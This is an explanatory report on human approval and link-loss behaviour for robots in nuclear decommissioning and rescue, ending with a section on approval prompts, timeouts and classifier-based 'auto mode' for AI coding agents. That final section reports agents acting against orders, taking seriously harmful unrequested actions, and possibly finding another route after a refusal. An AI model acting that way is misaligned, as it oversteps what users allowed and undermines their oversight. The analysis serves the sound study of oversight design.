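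In 2026 researchers reported a Wi-Fi receiver that tolerates high doses of radiation, intended for robots that dismantle nuclear plants. Such a receiver could keep accepting commands, including an order to stop, after ordinary radio parts had failed. The robot would still need a transmitter that lasts as long to send pictures back. The receiver also would not help signals pass through concrete, which was the difficulty at Hamaoka, so it would be most useful together with the second of Asama's measures, radio equipment installed inside the building.

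### A collapsed building and a mine

Robots have stopped for similar reasons at non-nuclear sites. Rescuers used small robots in the rubble of the World Trade Center after the attacks of 11 September 2001. One of them, a radio-controlled tracked robot called Solem, lost contact inside the rubble. Rescuers tried to pull it out by its safety rope, but the rope broke and the robot was left in the rubble.

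The rope was a loss-of-link measure that needed no software and would have worked on a robot with no power. It failed for much the same reason as Quince's cable, because rubble catches and cuts trailing lines. If the robot had backed out a short way by itself, it might have regained contact, but it might equally have wedged itself more tightly. Where people may be trapped under rubble, a robot that moves without an operator can also hurt someone.

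An explosion at the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand trapped 29 men in November 2010. The army sent in a bomb-disposal robot because gas made the tunnel too dangerous for rescuers. The robot broke down about 550 metres in, after water got into its electronics. Under Asama's classification, the causes were unknown surroundings and the use of a machine built for other work. Once the robot had short-circuited, no human approval or veto could have helped, and the practical remedy was a waterproof robot.

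Delay can do more harm at these sites. TEPCO could take 41 days to deal with its cameras because the melted fuel would still be there, but people awaiting rescue may die within hours. A rescue team may therefore reasonably let a robot keep searching without contact, and accept that it may lose the robot, where TEPCO would bring it back.

### Failure rates and unreported outages

Individual cases cannot show how often robots fail. *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combines figures from ten studies of unmanned ground vehicles, including one of the World Trade Center response. The studies covered 15 models in search and rescue or military use. The vehicles ran for an average of only 6 to 20 hours between failures. In one military trial, 35 failures occurred in 32 days.

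If failures come at a constant rate, those averages imply about a 10 to 28 per cent chance of failure in a two-hour mission, and a 39 to 81 per cent chance of at least one failure over five such missions. Quince completed most of its six missions, a good record by that standard for a machine its builders had adapted within weeks.

The main source of failure differed between studies. In one, half of the failures were in the effectors, the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings, while in another 54 per cent were in the control system. Carlson and Murphy also name limited radio range and too little bandwidth for video among the common causes. The figures are more than twenty years old, and current robots are probably more reliable. The figures also include small faults that a technician could repair on the spot, though no technician would be available inside a containment vessel.

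Such data are valuable because somebody recorded every failure, whatever its outcome. Accounts of disasters are much more selective. A company has to explain a robot that never comes back, but it has little reason to announce that a picture froze for forty seconds and then returned. Suppose that 30 of 100 missions suffer an outage and that two of those 30 robots are lost. A reader of the news would learn only of those two outages and would conclude that an outage nearly always ends in the loss of the robot, even though the other 28 robots came back.

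The best loss-of-link behaviour depends on how outages usually end. If most are short and harmless, a robot should usually hold for a while, and an elaborate automatic return could add risk for little benefit. If most are permanent, holding is the worst choice. The Fukushima cases don't show which is true there, because they leave out nearly all the outages that ended well.

The reported causes also deserve some caution, because TEPCO owned the site, ran or commissioned the missions, and then explained why they had failed, usually without being able to examine the robot. It inferred that a track had slipped into a gap from the last pictures and the robot's last movements. That may well be right, but a company may find it easier to report a difficult floor than an operator's error.

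### Micro-drones on a short battery

TEPCO's 2026 missions show what it has changed since the early losses. In March it flew two micro-drones inside the containment vessel of Unit 3. Each weighed 95 grams and could fly for about 13 minutes (TEPCO, 2026). They entered through an opening about 14 centimetres across. The device that carried them in had earlier failed to move forward, so engineers built a model of the pipe, including a misalignment found during an inspection, and used it to look for the cause.

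On 5 March the crew switched on the equipment at 9:31 and opened the isolation valve, which separates the vessel from the outside, at 11:06. The first drone took off at 11:34 and the second at 11:54, and each flew for about eight minutes. The crew closed the valve at 12:24 (TEPCO, 2026).

The crew spent two hours preparing for sixteen minutes of flight. It had several points before take-off at which to check the equipment and decide whether to continue, but little chance to do either afterwards. A drone that had used eight minutes of its battery had about five minutes left and could not hover until a long outage ended, so the crew had to decide before the flight what to do if contact was lost.

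### A 22-metre arm in Unit 2

The largest of the new machines is a robotic arm for Unit 2, which weighs 4.6 tonnes and is about 22 metres long including its wand, the slender end section that carries the tools. The International Research Institute for Nuclear Decommissioning (IRID) had worked on the project since 2017, according to IRID's *The Project for Development of Technology for Detailed Investigation* (2026). Iwaki Minpo's *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* (2026) reports that TEPCO postponed the arm's start four times.

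The arm enters through a passage with a gap of only 10 to 20 millimetres around it. Operators move it by running programs that engineers have tested on full-size models of the passage, rather than by steering it freely. TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (July 2026) explains that an operator moves the arm with a mouse while checking its joint angles, its speed and the details of the program. Camera pictures and a virtual model show how close the arm is to its surroundings. Operators change the tools and cameras with a second, two-armed machine, which they control by hand from a distance.

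This comes close to supervised autonomy, although the arm makes few choices of its own. Its movements are repeatable, which helps the person approving them, because the program that will run in the reactor has already passed tests on the model. The model cannot include obstacles that nobody has found, so the first three to four months go mainly to removing obstructions and making a 3D survey, before sampling begins.

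Several precautions address the failures of earlier machines. METI (2025), a progress report on the website of Japan's industry ministry, describes irradiation tests of the arm's cameras after the trouble in 2024. Some cameras did not reach the tolerance their manufacturer had stated, so the engineers chose others. These met their specification but still could not survive the whole planned dose. The two-armed machine will therefore replace these cameras during the work.

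In a test, operators also brought the arm back into its housing with all its cameras switched off, using only the control program and the virtual model. The sampling device had no such tested fallback when its video failed in 2024. But the arm was tested only for lost video, and commands still reached it. The virtual model also has to match the real vessel, and with a gap of 10 millimetres, a small shift could cause a collision.

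TEPCO monitors the electric current in the joint motors so that it can withdraw the arm for checks before a part fails. If the arm has to stay in the vessel, the operators straighten it while they still have full control, which makes it easier to recover in an emergency. TEPCO has also lengthened the daily working periods so that the arm spends less time in the vessel overall and absorbs less radiation.

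Each major malfunction has a planned response. If the arm's cameras fail, the operators withdraw the arm and replace the cameras. If the wand fails, they cut it off and recover the rest, which ends the investigation. If neither the arm nor the two-armed machine works, TEPCO would consider cutting the arm itself. The list of malfunctions includes a communication error in the controls of the two-armed machine, which the operators would handle by resetting it or switching it off and on. The list does not include a communication error in the arm's controls.

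Communication had already failed once in testing. Engineers sprayed water inside the housing because condensation had formed there during the earlier sampling work, and water seeped into a connector and caused a communication error. They sealed the connector and repeated the test successfully, according to the April edition of *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026). Only a test under realistic conditions was likely to expose this fault, and that test came in the last part of the programme.

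### A brake that would not release

If the power fails, the arm's brakes hold it in place so that it does not drop several tonnes of metal onto the reactor floor, but its joints then stay locked until power returns. In each joint, a permanent magnet locks the motor when the power is off. When the power is switched on, an electromagnet cancels the magnet's pull and a spring releases the brake.

In July 2026 the brake in one joint would not release. Engineers had replaced the joint's drive during maintenance, and it had passed its tests afterwards. They found that the control system was sending its commands and the wiring was sound. Raising the voltage and shaking the motor did not release the brake, and they concluded that the fault was mechanical and the motor needed replacing.

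The arm was still in its housing, with the valve to the vessel closed. If the brake had jammed inside the vessel, the operators might not have been able to fold the arm for its return through the passage, even with a good communication link. A brake that holds by default protects against a loss of power, but one faulty part can then prevent a withdrawal. The control software, not the brake, determines what happens if the commands stop while the power stays on.

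### Who approves each step

On 2 October 2026, TEPCO opened the valve, inserted the arm into the vessel at 10 a.m. and moved it in about 1.2 metres. The crew washed away deposits with high-pressure water and closed the valve after 1 p.m., according to Jiji Press' *福島第１原発２号機を調査*. The investigation should take about half a year. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* reports that TEPCO expects to start removing debris in 2027 and to collect a few grams, compared with about 0.9 grams in total from the first two attempts.

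The order of work resembles staged authorisation. The crew clears a route, surveys the vessel and only then takes a sample, and the valve is a physical stopping point between one day's work and the next. The movement programs divide the job into smaller steps. TEPCO says its own operators run the arm, but does not say who approves each program on the day, whether that person sees the same pictures as the operator, or what happens to an approval if the pictures change. These details matter because the pipes were arranged in the wrong order in 2024, even though that job also had a procedure and people responsible for checking it.

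## Current practice, operators' views and safety rules

At most nuclear sites, a person controls the robot throughout, so the question of who approves its next step hardly arises. In Lancaster University's *Developing semi-automatic nuclear decommissioning robots*, James Taylor, a professor of control engineering, calls direct teleoperation the standard in nuclear decommissioning. Some robots can carry out an approved step by themselves, and one has cut metal in a working radioactive cell, but they are not yet in everyday use.

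### Preparing a robot for a radioactive room

*From traditional robotic deployments towards assisted robotic deployments in nuclear decommissioning* (López Pulgarin et al., 2025) describes how professional teams prepare a mission. The article, written by staff at the University of Manchester and the engineering contractor Amentum, offers experience and opinion rather than an experiment. They say the biggest difficulty is usually that nobody knows exactly what is in the room. Drawings are often incomplete or out of date. They cite research that reports a gap of up to 300 per cent between the preliminary plan and the work required.

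A team therefore surveys the room first, with cameras, laser scanners and radiation sensors, and adapts or builds a robot for the job. Operators train on a physical mock-up with the same or similar controls. The mock-up can also give them camera angles they will not have in the real room, which helps during development. The last rehearsals, however, should probably use only the views the real robot can send.

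López Pulgarin and colleagues give two rules of thumb for any deployment: "do not make the situation worse" and "do not get stuck". These rules can conflict after a link failure, because a robot that stays still is less likely to cause damage but may never get out.

Teams look for such problems beforehand in a hazard and operability study, or HazOp. Engineers use guide words such as "no" and "late" to ask what would happen if each part of a process deviated from the plan. The table gives an invented example for the message that approves a cut by the pipe robot.

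| Guide word | Deviation | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| No | The approval never arrives | Keep the blade off; withdraw at a set battery level |
| Late | The approval arrives after liquid has started to run | Give the approval an expiry time |
| More | The same approval arrives twice and starts a second cut | Let each approval work only once |
| Part of | The approval arrives without the permitted depth of cut | Reject incomplete messages |
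| Other than | The approval refers to a different pipe | Tie the approval to one picture and one cut line |

Fault tree analysis works backwards from an unwanted event to its causes. Under approval by consent, the robot cuts the wrong pipe only if it proposes a wrong cut and the operator accepts it. If 5 per cent of proposals are wrong and the operator accepts 2 per cent of the wrong ones, one proposal in 1,000 leads to a wrong cut. The 2 per cent has to be measured on wrong proposals, because the operator's general error rate might make the risk look too low. For example, a picture that hides a second pipe could mislead both the software and the operator.

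The team puts its analyses and test results into a safety case, the set of documents it must use to convince the site's owner and the regulator that the work is safe. In Britain, the team is also expected to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would take disproportionate time, trouble or money. This standard might easily justify a short-range backup radio, but perhaps not a second robot kept ready for every mission.

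### Robot dogs at Sellafield

A new robot can take a long time to become part of ordinary work, as the four-legged robot Spot did at Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England. Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* gives Spot's history there.

| Period | Work with Spot |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Three-day trial |
| 2022–23 | Demonstrations of walking and 3D scanning in active areas |
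| 2023–24 | First deployment in a highly radioactive area |
| 2025 | Trial in which operators controlled the robot from outside the licensed site |
| Next step | Move from trials to routine operations |

The company says it "is now using" the robots, but also that it will now move them from trials into routine operations. Spot has repeatedly inspected real radioactive areas, but Sellafield does not yet treat it as standard equipment.

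Robotic swabbing, a more delicate task, is still at the trial stage. Health physics staff at Sellafield wipe surfaces with paper filters hundreds of times a day to check for contamination. Sellafield Ltd's *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield*, published in February 2026, describes a trial in which Spot did this with a tool on its arm. The operator moved a hand controller with touch feedback, and software turned the movements into commands for the arm in real time. In a restricted area that held radioactive material, Spot wiped up blue chalk that simulated a spill and brought the sample back.

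The trial showed that the arm can make the wiping motion and collect something from the surface. Because it used chalk, the trial could not show whether a robot's swab would give the same radiation reading as a person's. Sellafield Ltd published no comparison of accuracy or time.

An operator teleoperated the arm, although Spot keeps its own balance. If the link failed halfway through a swab, the arm would have no further movements to copy. This would probably lose one sample, so holding still would usually be good enough. Delay could cause more trouble than a failed link, because it can make force-feedback control unstable, and controlling the robot from outside the site may lengthen the link.

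Swabbing would also suit staged authorisation. An operator could mark a patch of wall and let the robot wipe it with a tested motion, sending one short message instead of a stream of hand movements. Small savings on each swab would add up over hundreds of swabs a day.

### The case for assisted control

López Pulgarin and colleagues want nuclear sites to add help for the operator in stages. The simplest form restricts the tool to moving in one direction or plane, which would stop the pipe robot's saw blade from twisting in the cut. The next adds automatic collision avoidance. The third provides programmed actions, such as opening a hatch, picking up a tool or returning to the start. The most advanced form combines all of these and lets the operator or the software switch between them and manual control.

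They argue that programmed actions are useful where the operator cannot get complete sensor feedback, as often happens in a cramped, hazardous space. Such actions are useful with a fixed tool rack, but they are riskier around loose pipework, because without adequate sensing the robot will repeat the same path after something has moved into it.

More assistance also means more software to test, and López Pulgarin and colleagues acknowledge that the added complexity makes a system harder to validate. They suggest training operators on a simulated copy of the site that lets them feel contact forces. A site often has only one or two of the actual robots, so a simulator would let more people practise. They could also practise losing the link halfway through a cut without risking the robot.

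Regulation is a further obstacle because, according to López Pulgarin and colleagues, the rules in the United Kingdom and most other countries often require the operator to be in complete control of a remote vehicle or tool. They conclude that assisted robots must let the operator return smoothly to manual control when something fails. This is a sound remedy for a software fault, but it does not help when the communication link has failed. The safety case for a semi-autonomous robot would have to cover both kinds of failure.

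### Cutting with a few mouse clicks

Engineers at Lancaster University built a system that does almost the same job as the pipe robot. A camera on a two-armed mobile robot sends a picture to the operator, who instructs the robot with four mouse clicks. The robot then grasps the pipe and cuts it. The university reports that operators using this system outperformed operators using joysticks, and that it reduced workload and operation time. However, only a few operators took part, and the tests were in a laboratory. The camera was a Microsoft Kinect, a consumer device that would need shielding from radiation.

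The four clicks authorise the grasp and the cut together. This saves time, but a poor grasp may become visible only after the gripper has closed, when the operator has already authorised the cut. A second approval between the two actions would add one exchange, which seems worthwhile even with a 30-second wait because the cut is irreversible.

Researchers at Birmingham took semi-autonomous cutting into a real radioactive cell, as described in National Centre for Nuclear Robotics' *Semi-autonomous robotic cutting*. The work goes in four steps:

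1. The robot captures a 3D image of the metal object.
2. The operator uses a mouse to set where the cut starts and ends.
3. Software plans a path over the surface that keeps the tool at the right distance and angle, and plans joint movements that avoid obstacles.
4. The robot follows the path and makes the cut.

The older method requires a person to stand near the robot and teach it a long list of tool positions. That is practical in a factory that makes the same part thousands of times, but not in a building where every object is different.

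The team demonstrated the system in a live hot cell, a shielded room for radioactive material, at the Springfields nuclear site in England. The team rates the technology at level 7 on a nine-level scale of readiness, which means a prototype has worked in realistic operating conditions. The National Centre for Nuclear Robotics claims that nobody has repeated this. If so, the demonstration is impressive evidence that the method can work, but the method is clearly not in routine use.

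In the demonstration, a robot at a British nuclear site made a cut for which the operator had set only the end points, so the rule about complete control cannot everywhere mean that a person must steer each movement. The rule may require only that the operator can stop the robot or take over. But the software chooses the route between the two points and may bend it around an obstacle, so the operator should see and approve the whole planned path.

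### A rescue robot that asks for confirmation

The operator of a rescue robot may not know in advance which steps will need approval. *Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2023) describes an interface from the Technical University of Darmstadt for robots that inspect industrial plants and search disaster sites. It lets operators control a robot directly with a gamepad, order single actions such as driving to a marked point, or supervise missions.

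In a supervised mission, the robot works through a list of tasks while the operator watches its planned path, camera images and current task. The operator can pause, resume or stop the mission, skip a task or go back to the previous one. The robot can also request input from the operator, such as confirmation that it has found a victim. It does not do this before every task, so most of the mission proceeds unless the operator intervenes.

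If the software waits for the operator to confirm a possible victim, it will not record a false detection while the link is down. But the pause button will not work either, so the robot could continue with tasks that need no confirmation.

Fabian and von Stryk recommend using the on-screen emergency stop only in non-critical situations, because its signal travels over the ordinary network. Physical stop buttons on their robots work independently of the software. The interface shows the delay and frame rate in the corner of each camera picture, which helps the operator avoid approving something based on an old view.

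The operators sometimes forgot which mode they were in. Several times, one of them thought the gamepad controlled the arm when it was driving the robot, and the robot bumped into things, so the developers gave arm control its own colour scheme across the whole screen. Operators could make a similar mistake with approvals if the same button means "continue driving" on one screen and "start the blade" on another.

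Between 2017 and 2023, the Darmstadt team used versions of the interface in several competitions, winning two, and in a real deployment after a 2022 fire in a residential complex in Essen. One recurring event takes place in a nuclear power plant where some areas have little wireless coverage, so robots need to navigate by themselves to avoid getting stuck. The interface's use in these competitions and in Essen is good evidence that it is usable. Fabian and von Stryk did not compare it with another interface, so they cannot say how much the confirmations or the pause button contributed.

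### What police officers wanted from a robot

*Situational Graphs for Robotic First Responders* (Meijer, Kemmeren and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot being developed for the Dutch police to send into illegal drug laboratories, which may contain toxic or explosive chemicals and sometimes suspects. Four officers who find and dismantle such laboratories tried the robot in a mock-up that the police use for training. They gave feedback after this practical test rather than in a formal interview study.

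The robot was a Spot with an arm. It built a map as it explored, and marked the places it had visited, the openings it had not yet tried and the objects it had detected. The operator could choose among four degrees of autonomy, a much coarser scale than the ten levels of automation:

- the robot chooses where to go and plans the route;
- the operator chooses the destination and the robot plans the route;
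- the operator selects one available action, such as opening a door;
- the operator controls the movements directly.

Under its rules, the robot had to ask the operator to take over whenever it detected a person or a container. It could therefore search the rooms alone, but a human had to handle the chemicals. After five minutes of instruction on the hand controls and a short explanation of the screen, the officers supervised a search for three hazards and took control twice to move a bottle representing a toxic chemical into a safe box.

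Their feedback was positive overall. They liked being able to change the degree of autonomy because it let them step in if the robot failed. Even when they controlled the whole mission by hand, they valued the map's reminders of rooms they had missed and the robot's ability to drive itself to the next unexplored room. They also valued its ability to return to radio range by itself when communication was poor.

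But the officers felt that "autonomy first, teleoperation second" was a big step from the robots they used at the time. They were more comfortable with "teleoperation first, autonomy second". An officer may want to drive the robot while the link works and still want it to return automatically when the link fails. People may object less to autonomy that starts only when nobody can give commands.

The evidence is slight because four people took part, the system's developers collected their opinions, and the control station was, for practical reasons, in the same room as the robot. Nobody tested whether the officers would still favour an automatic return if the robot had to pass a suspect or a spilled chemical on the way. Their preference might also change with practice, as it did for the two operators in Brisbane.

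There is even less evidence of this kind from nuclear operators. The published views come mainly from engineers who develop or deploy the robots, and they have professional reasons to favour new technology. It would be more useful to survey the people who work the controls about which steps they would let a robot finish after losing contact.

### What machinery law requires when the signal is lost

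The European Union's Machinery Directive of 2006 requires remote-controlled mobile machinery to stop automatically and immediately if it detects no valid control signal within a specified time. This is the hold behaviour, triggered by a timeout. It protects any worker in the path of a vehicle that nobody is steering.

The rule fits the pipe robot less well, because stopping halfway through a cut may be unsafe and retreating automatically would probably conflict with a duty to stop at once. A designer could meet the rule more safely by supporting the pipe on both sides before the cut starts, so that the robot can stop at any point.

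The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) is due to replace the directive in January 2027. It adds requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, including a supervisory function. A white paper by HMS Networks, which sells industrial communication equipment, explains that a supervisor must be able to receive information about the machine remotely, and connects this function to safe remote stopping. Remote supervision and remote stopping both depend on a working communication link, so a manufacturer still has to decide what the machine does without one.

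Several of the robots described here may fall outside the regulation. It exempts machinery for nuclear installations, but only if compliance could undermine the installation's nuclear safety. A site might argue, for example, that an immediate stop would leave a heavy load hanging over spent fuel. The argument for exempting a small inspection robot would be weaker. Machinery specially designed for police use is also exempt, but a standard Spot bought by the police would not obviously qualify. A prototype built for temporary use in a research laboratory is exempt too.

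Nuclear sites often need custom machines, which affects who is responsible. Under the regulation, a company that builds machinery and puts it into service for its own use counts as the manufacturer. The regulation also covers later software changes. Adding autonomous cutting to an arm the site had bought could count as a "substantial modification" if it created a hazard that required a new protective device and changes to the safety controls. The site might then have to reassess the machine's safety.

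Another requirement is that an unsupervised machine must give a warning by sound or light if a fault in it could endanger people. No one would hear the warning in a sealed reactor room, but in a collapsed building, a robot that has lost contact with its operator could use it to alert a trapped person or nearby rescuer before reversing.

### Hold points and nuclear regulators

Nuclear work used staged authorisation, in the form of hold points, long before semi-autonomous robots. A hold point is a stage in a procedure that work may not pass until a named person or organisation releases it. For example, an inspector may have to check a weld and sign for it before a crew closes a vessel. If the inspector does not come, the crew must wait, so a hold point is a form of approval by consent.

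Quality plans also use witness points, which work more like approval unless vetoed. The crew must tell the inspector when the step will take place, but may go ahead at the agreed time if nobody attends. Planners normally reserve hold points for steps that would be hard to inspect or reverse later. On the same principle, starting the pipe robot's blade should be a hold point, and driving the robot to the pipe could be a witness point.

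A witness point depends on the inspector having received the notice. A robot should therefore require an acknowledgement before its countdown starts.

Planners also tend to place hold points where the work can wait safely for days. A robot's approval points should meet the same condition, so it should not, for example, stop to ask for approval when a pipe is half cut.

Regulators can impose hold points on whole projects. The standard licence for British nuclear sites allows the Office for Nuclear Regulation to require its consent before decommissioning moves from one stage to the next. These stages may last months or years. The operating company, not the regulator, approves individual cuts and must justify those decisions in its safety case.

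According to *Lessons learned* (Mitchell, Baniqued and colleagues, 2023), the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body responsible for cleaning up Britain's older nuclear sites, favours robots with a human in the loop for measuring radiation. "Human in the loop" can describe very different arrangements. Mitchell and colleagues demonstrated a team of robots in a test building with no radioactive material, where one person coordinated them through a digital model of the site. Wireless coverage there was limited, so the survey data went into the model only after the mission. This delay is acceptable for a radiation map, but an operator could not use such data to approve a cut during the mission.

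*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, published in 2024 by the British, Canadian and US nuclear regulators, advises developers to consider both the consequences of an AI failure and the system's degree of autonomy. Considering the two together makes sense for robots, because a survey drone that chooses its own route might need less supervision than a saw that makes only one decision.

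### Japan's plan for AI-controlled robots

Japan now intends to give robots more autonomy at Fukushima Daiichi. *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* (김, 2026) relays a 30 August report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the government and TEPCO plan to use "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots autonomously, for work that includes retrieving melted fuel. They want to set up a consortium with companies and universities before the end of 2026 to discuss how to use it. The economy ministry plans to budget about 400 billion yen for related work.

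The candidates include drones that survey the buildings, robots that collect data, and arms that cut and remove pipes. They would mostly inspect the buildings and clear obstacles before larger retrieval machines arrive, because people cannot easily enter to do this work. TEPCO plans to start removing large quantities of debris from Unit 3 in the 2037 financial year.

The amount of debris helps to explain the interest in autonomy. The three damaged reactors hold 880 tons of it (Ida, 2026, *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup*). The government and TEPCO aim to finish decommissioning by 2051 (The Japan News, 2026, *Fukushima N-Plant Debris Retrieval Robot to Be Deployed*). Removing the debris evenly over the 14 years from 2037 would mean taking out about 170 kilograms a day. At one kilogram per approved step, someone would have to approve about 170 steps a day,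 and the current 22-metre arm is expected to collect only a few grams.

BeABLE, a firm from Fukushima Prefecture, is building a factory of about 3,000 square metres in the town of Futaba and expects to open it in March 2027, according to *Японская компания создаёт ИИ-роботов для работы в самых опасных зонах АЭС «Фукусима-1»* (2026). The company will use the factory to simulate dismantling work and test autonomous control. It had almost no experience with remote machinery before it took down a 120-metre exhaust stack at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2019 and 2020. Wind and vibration caused problems with the remote cutting equipment, and the company's engineers had to modify the system several times.

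Reports of the Japanese plan describe no arrangement for human approval, perhaps because the consortium has yet to form and the robots are still candidates. TEPCO's operators already run tested movement programs, and this practice could carry over fairly easily to a pipe-cutting arm. But if the arm worked out its own movements from what it saw, nobody could test each one on a model beforehand. The consortium would then have to decide which movements a person must approve, and what the arm should do with a half-cut pipe if the operator cannot answer.

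## AI agents: approval records and incident reports

Companies that build AI agents have had to decide which actions need a person's approval, a question that Japan's robot consortium has not yet addressed. Most of these agents write software, and some handle files or email. People approve or refuse their actions many times a day, so the companies can measure far more approvals than any of the robot trials did. Several users and one developer have also publicly described an agent acting against orders.

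### How an agent asks for approval

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request such as "delete these 40 messages", and an ordinary program carries it out. That program can hold the call until a person approves it, whatever the model writes. An instruction such as "ask me first" can't enforce that wait, because it is only more text for the model to take into account.

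OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how agents built with the company's tools pause for human approval. When a tool call needs review, the program records an interruption instead of carrying out the call. It then returns the pending calls and a saved state. A person approves or rejects each call, and the program resumes the same run from the saved state. OpenAI's *Results and state* explains that a paused run has no final answer because it has not finished.

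An agent's run can also end when the agent needs an answer. AG-UI's *Interrupts*, which documents a protocol for connecting agents to user interfaces, describes this design, in which the user's software then starts a new run that includes the answer.

With either design, an approval can be out of date by the time it arrives, as it could for the pipe robot. If the user waits until morning to approve deleting 40 messages, a customer may have replied to one of them overnight.

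Approval becomes more complicated still when one agent calls another. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a developer can require approval before the main agent calls a second agent, and again before the second agent uses a tool. Both requests appear in the main run. Someone who approves only the call to the second agent has little idea what that agent will do.

The person approving a command also depends on the text on the screen. OpenClaw is an agent program that runs on a user's own computer and takes orders through chat apps. In February 2026 its developers fixed a fault in its approval requests. According to the release notes, a request could display a misleading version of a command and hide part of what would run (OpenClaw, 2026), so even a careful reader could have approved the wrong command.

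### When nobody answers a request

Developers have to choose what happens when an approval request gets no reply. LangGraph, LangChain's tool for building agents, saves the agent's state and waits indefinitely. OpenClaw has a separate setting for requests that cannot reach any approval screen. Builderforce's *Exec Approvals* documents a time limit in CoderClaw, a similar program.

| Software | Result if no answer comes |
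|---|---|
| OpenAI's tools | The run stays unfinished until someone approves or rejects the call |
| LangGraph | The run waits indefinitely |
| OpenClaw | With no approval screen in reach, the program blocks the command by default |
| CoderClaw | The program treats the request as refused when the time limit expires |

All four defaults amount to approval by consent, but waiting and refusing have different effects. A run that waits can resume when the person returns, even days later. After a refusal, the agent can move on to something else immediately. It might report that it lacked permission or look for another way to reach the same result. Looking for another way is risky if the person would have objected to the result and not just the method.

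OpenClaw's users can change the default. One alternative permits only commands on a list the user approved in advance. Another, called "full", lets a command run when the user cannot be reached. This gives the user even less protection than approval unless vetoed, because nobody is warned or given time to object.

Requiring a person's approval can cause problems even when the person is available. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* reports that users could not start a large task and walk away, because the agent would soon stop to ask for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second problem, approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

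### What a 97 per cent approval rate can show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents before starting work. Anthropic concludes that many users click through the prompts by reflex.

The 97 per cent approval rate does not establish this by itself. Suppose that 1,000 prompts include 30 that the user ought to refuse. A user who reads every prompt and refuses those 30 has the same approval rate as one who refuses 30 at random, but the second user catches only about one of the bad prompts on average. Only someone who knew which prompts were bad could tell the two users apart.

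The comparison with plans is suggestive, but users may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different design. The approval rate does show that the prompts seldom change anything, since users refuse about one in 33.

The rate also leaves out every command that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. If the most impatient users no longer see prompts, the people who still answer them may be more careful than average. Anthropic does not say how many prompts the 97 per cent is based on or what period it covers.

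### A test with one dangerous prompt

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers to measure whether people notice a dangerous command. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

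Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is evidence of the decline in attention that the short robot experiments could not measure, although part of the drop may be because testers who click quickly also get through more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting a real database might do better. Even so, the overall catch rate of 13.6 per cent would have to rise a lot before the prompts were a dependable safeguard.

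Anthropic gave the same commands to its "auto mode", in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, checks each tool call in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, about 5 per cent, well below their overall rate. Adding a person as a second check would therefore have helped very little in this experiment, probably because the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise as risky.

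However, a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment. The nearest figure comes from one customer, Gusto, where about 10 per cent of sessions included at least one block.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, another model graded the harm, and Anthropic does not say how many sessions it examined. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates for ordinary use.

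In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Users see far fewer approval requests in this mode. When its classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval.

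Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is consistent with its results if people read one important request more carefully than the fiftieth routine one, but the experiment did not test whether they do.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users supervised Claude Code before the default changed. Its comparison of automatic approval and interruptions used interactive sessions of people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

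| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20 per cent, below 50 sessions | Over 40 per cent, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5 per cent, at around 10 sessions | About 9 per cent |

A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures fit that explanation, but also others. Someone who approves every action can refuse one, so they seldom need to interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction.

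The most experienced group is unusual too. To reach 750 sessions within the five months before publication, a new user would have needed about five sessions a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show how much their habits changed.

Interrupting an agent requires someone to be watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough for most people to watch. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. The study did not measure whether anyone was watching.

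Claude Code also stops to ask questions. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Anthropic did not break the questions down by user experience. In about 35 per cent of its stops, the agent offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it sought approval or confirmation.

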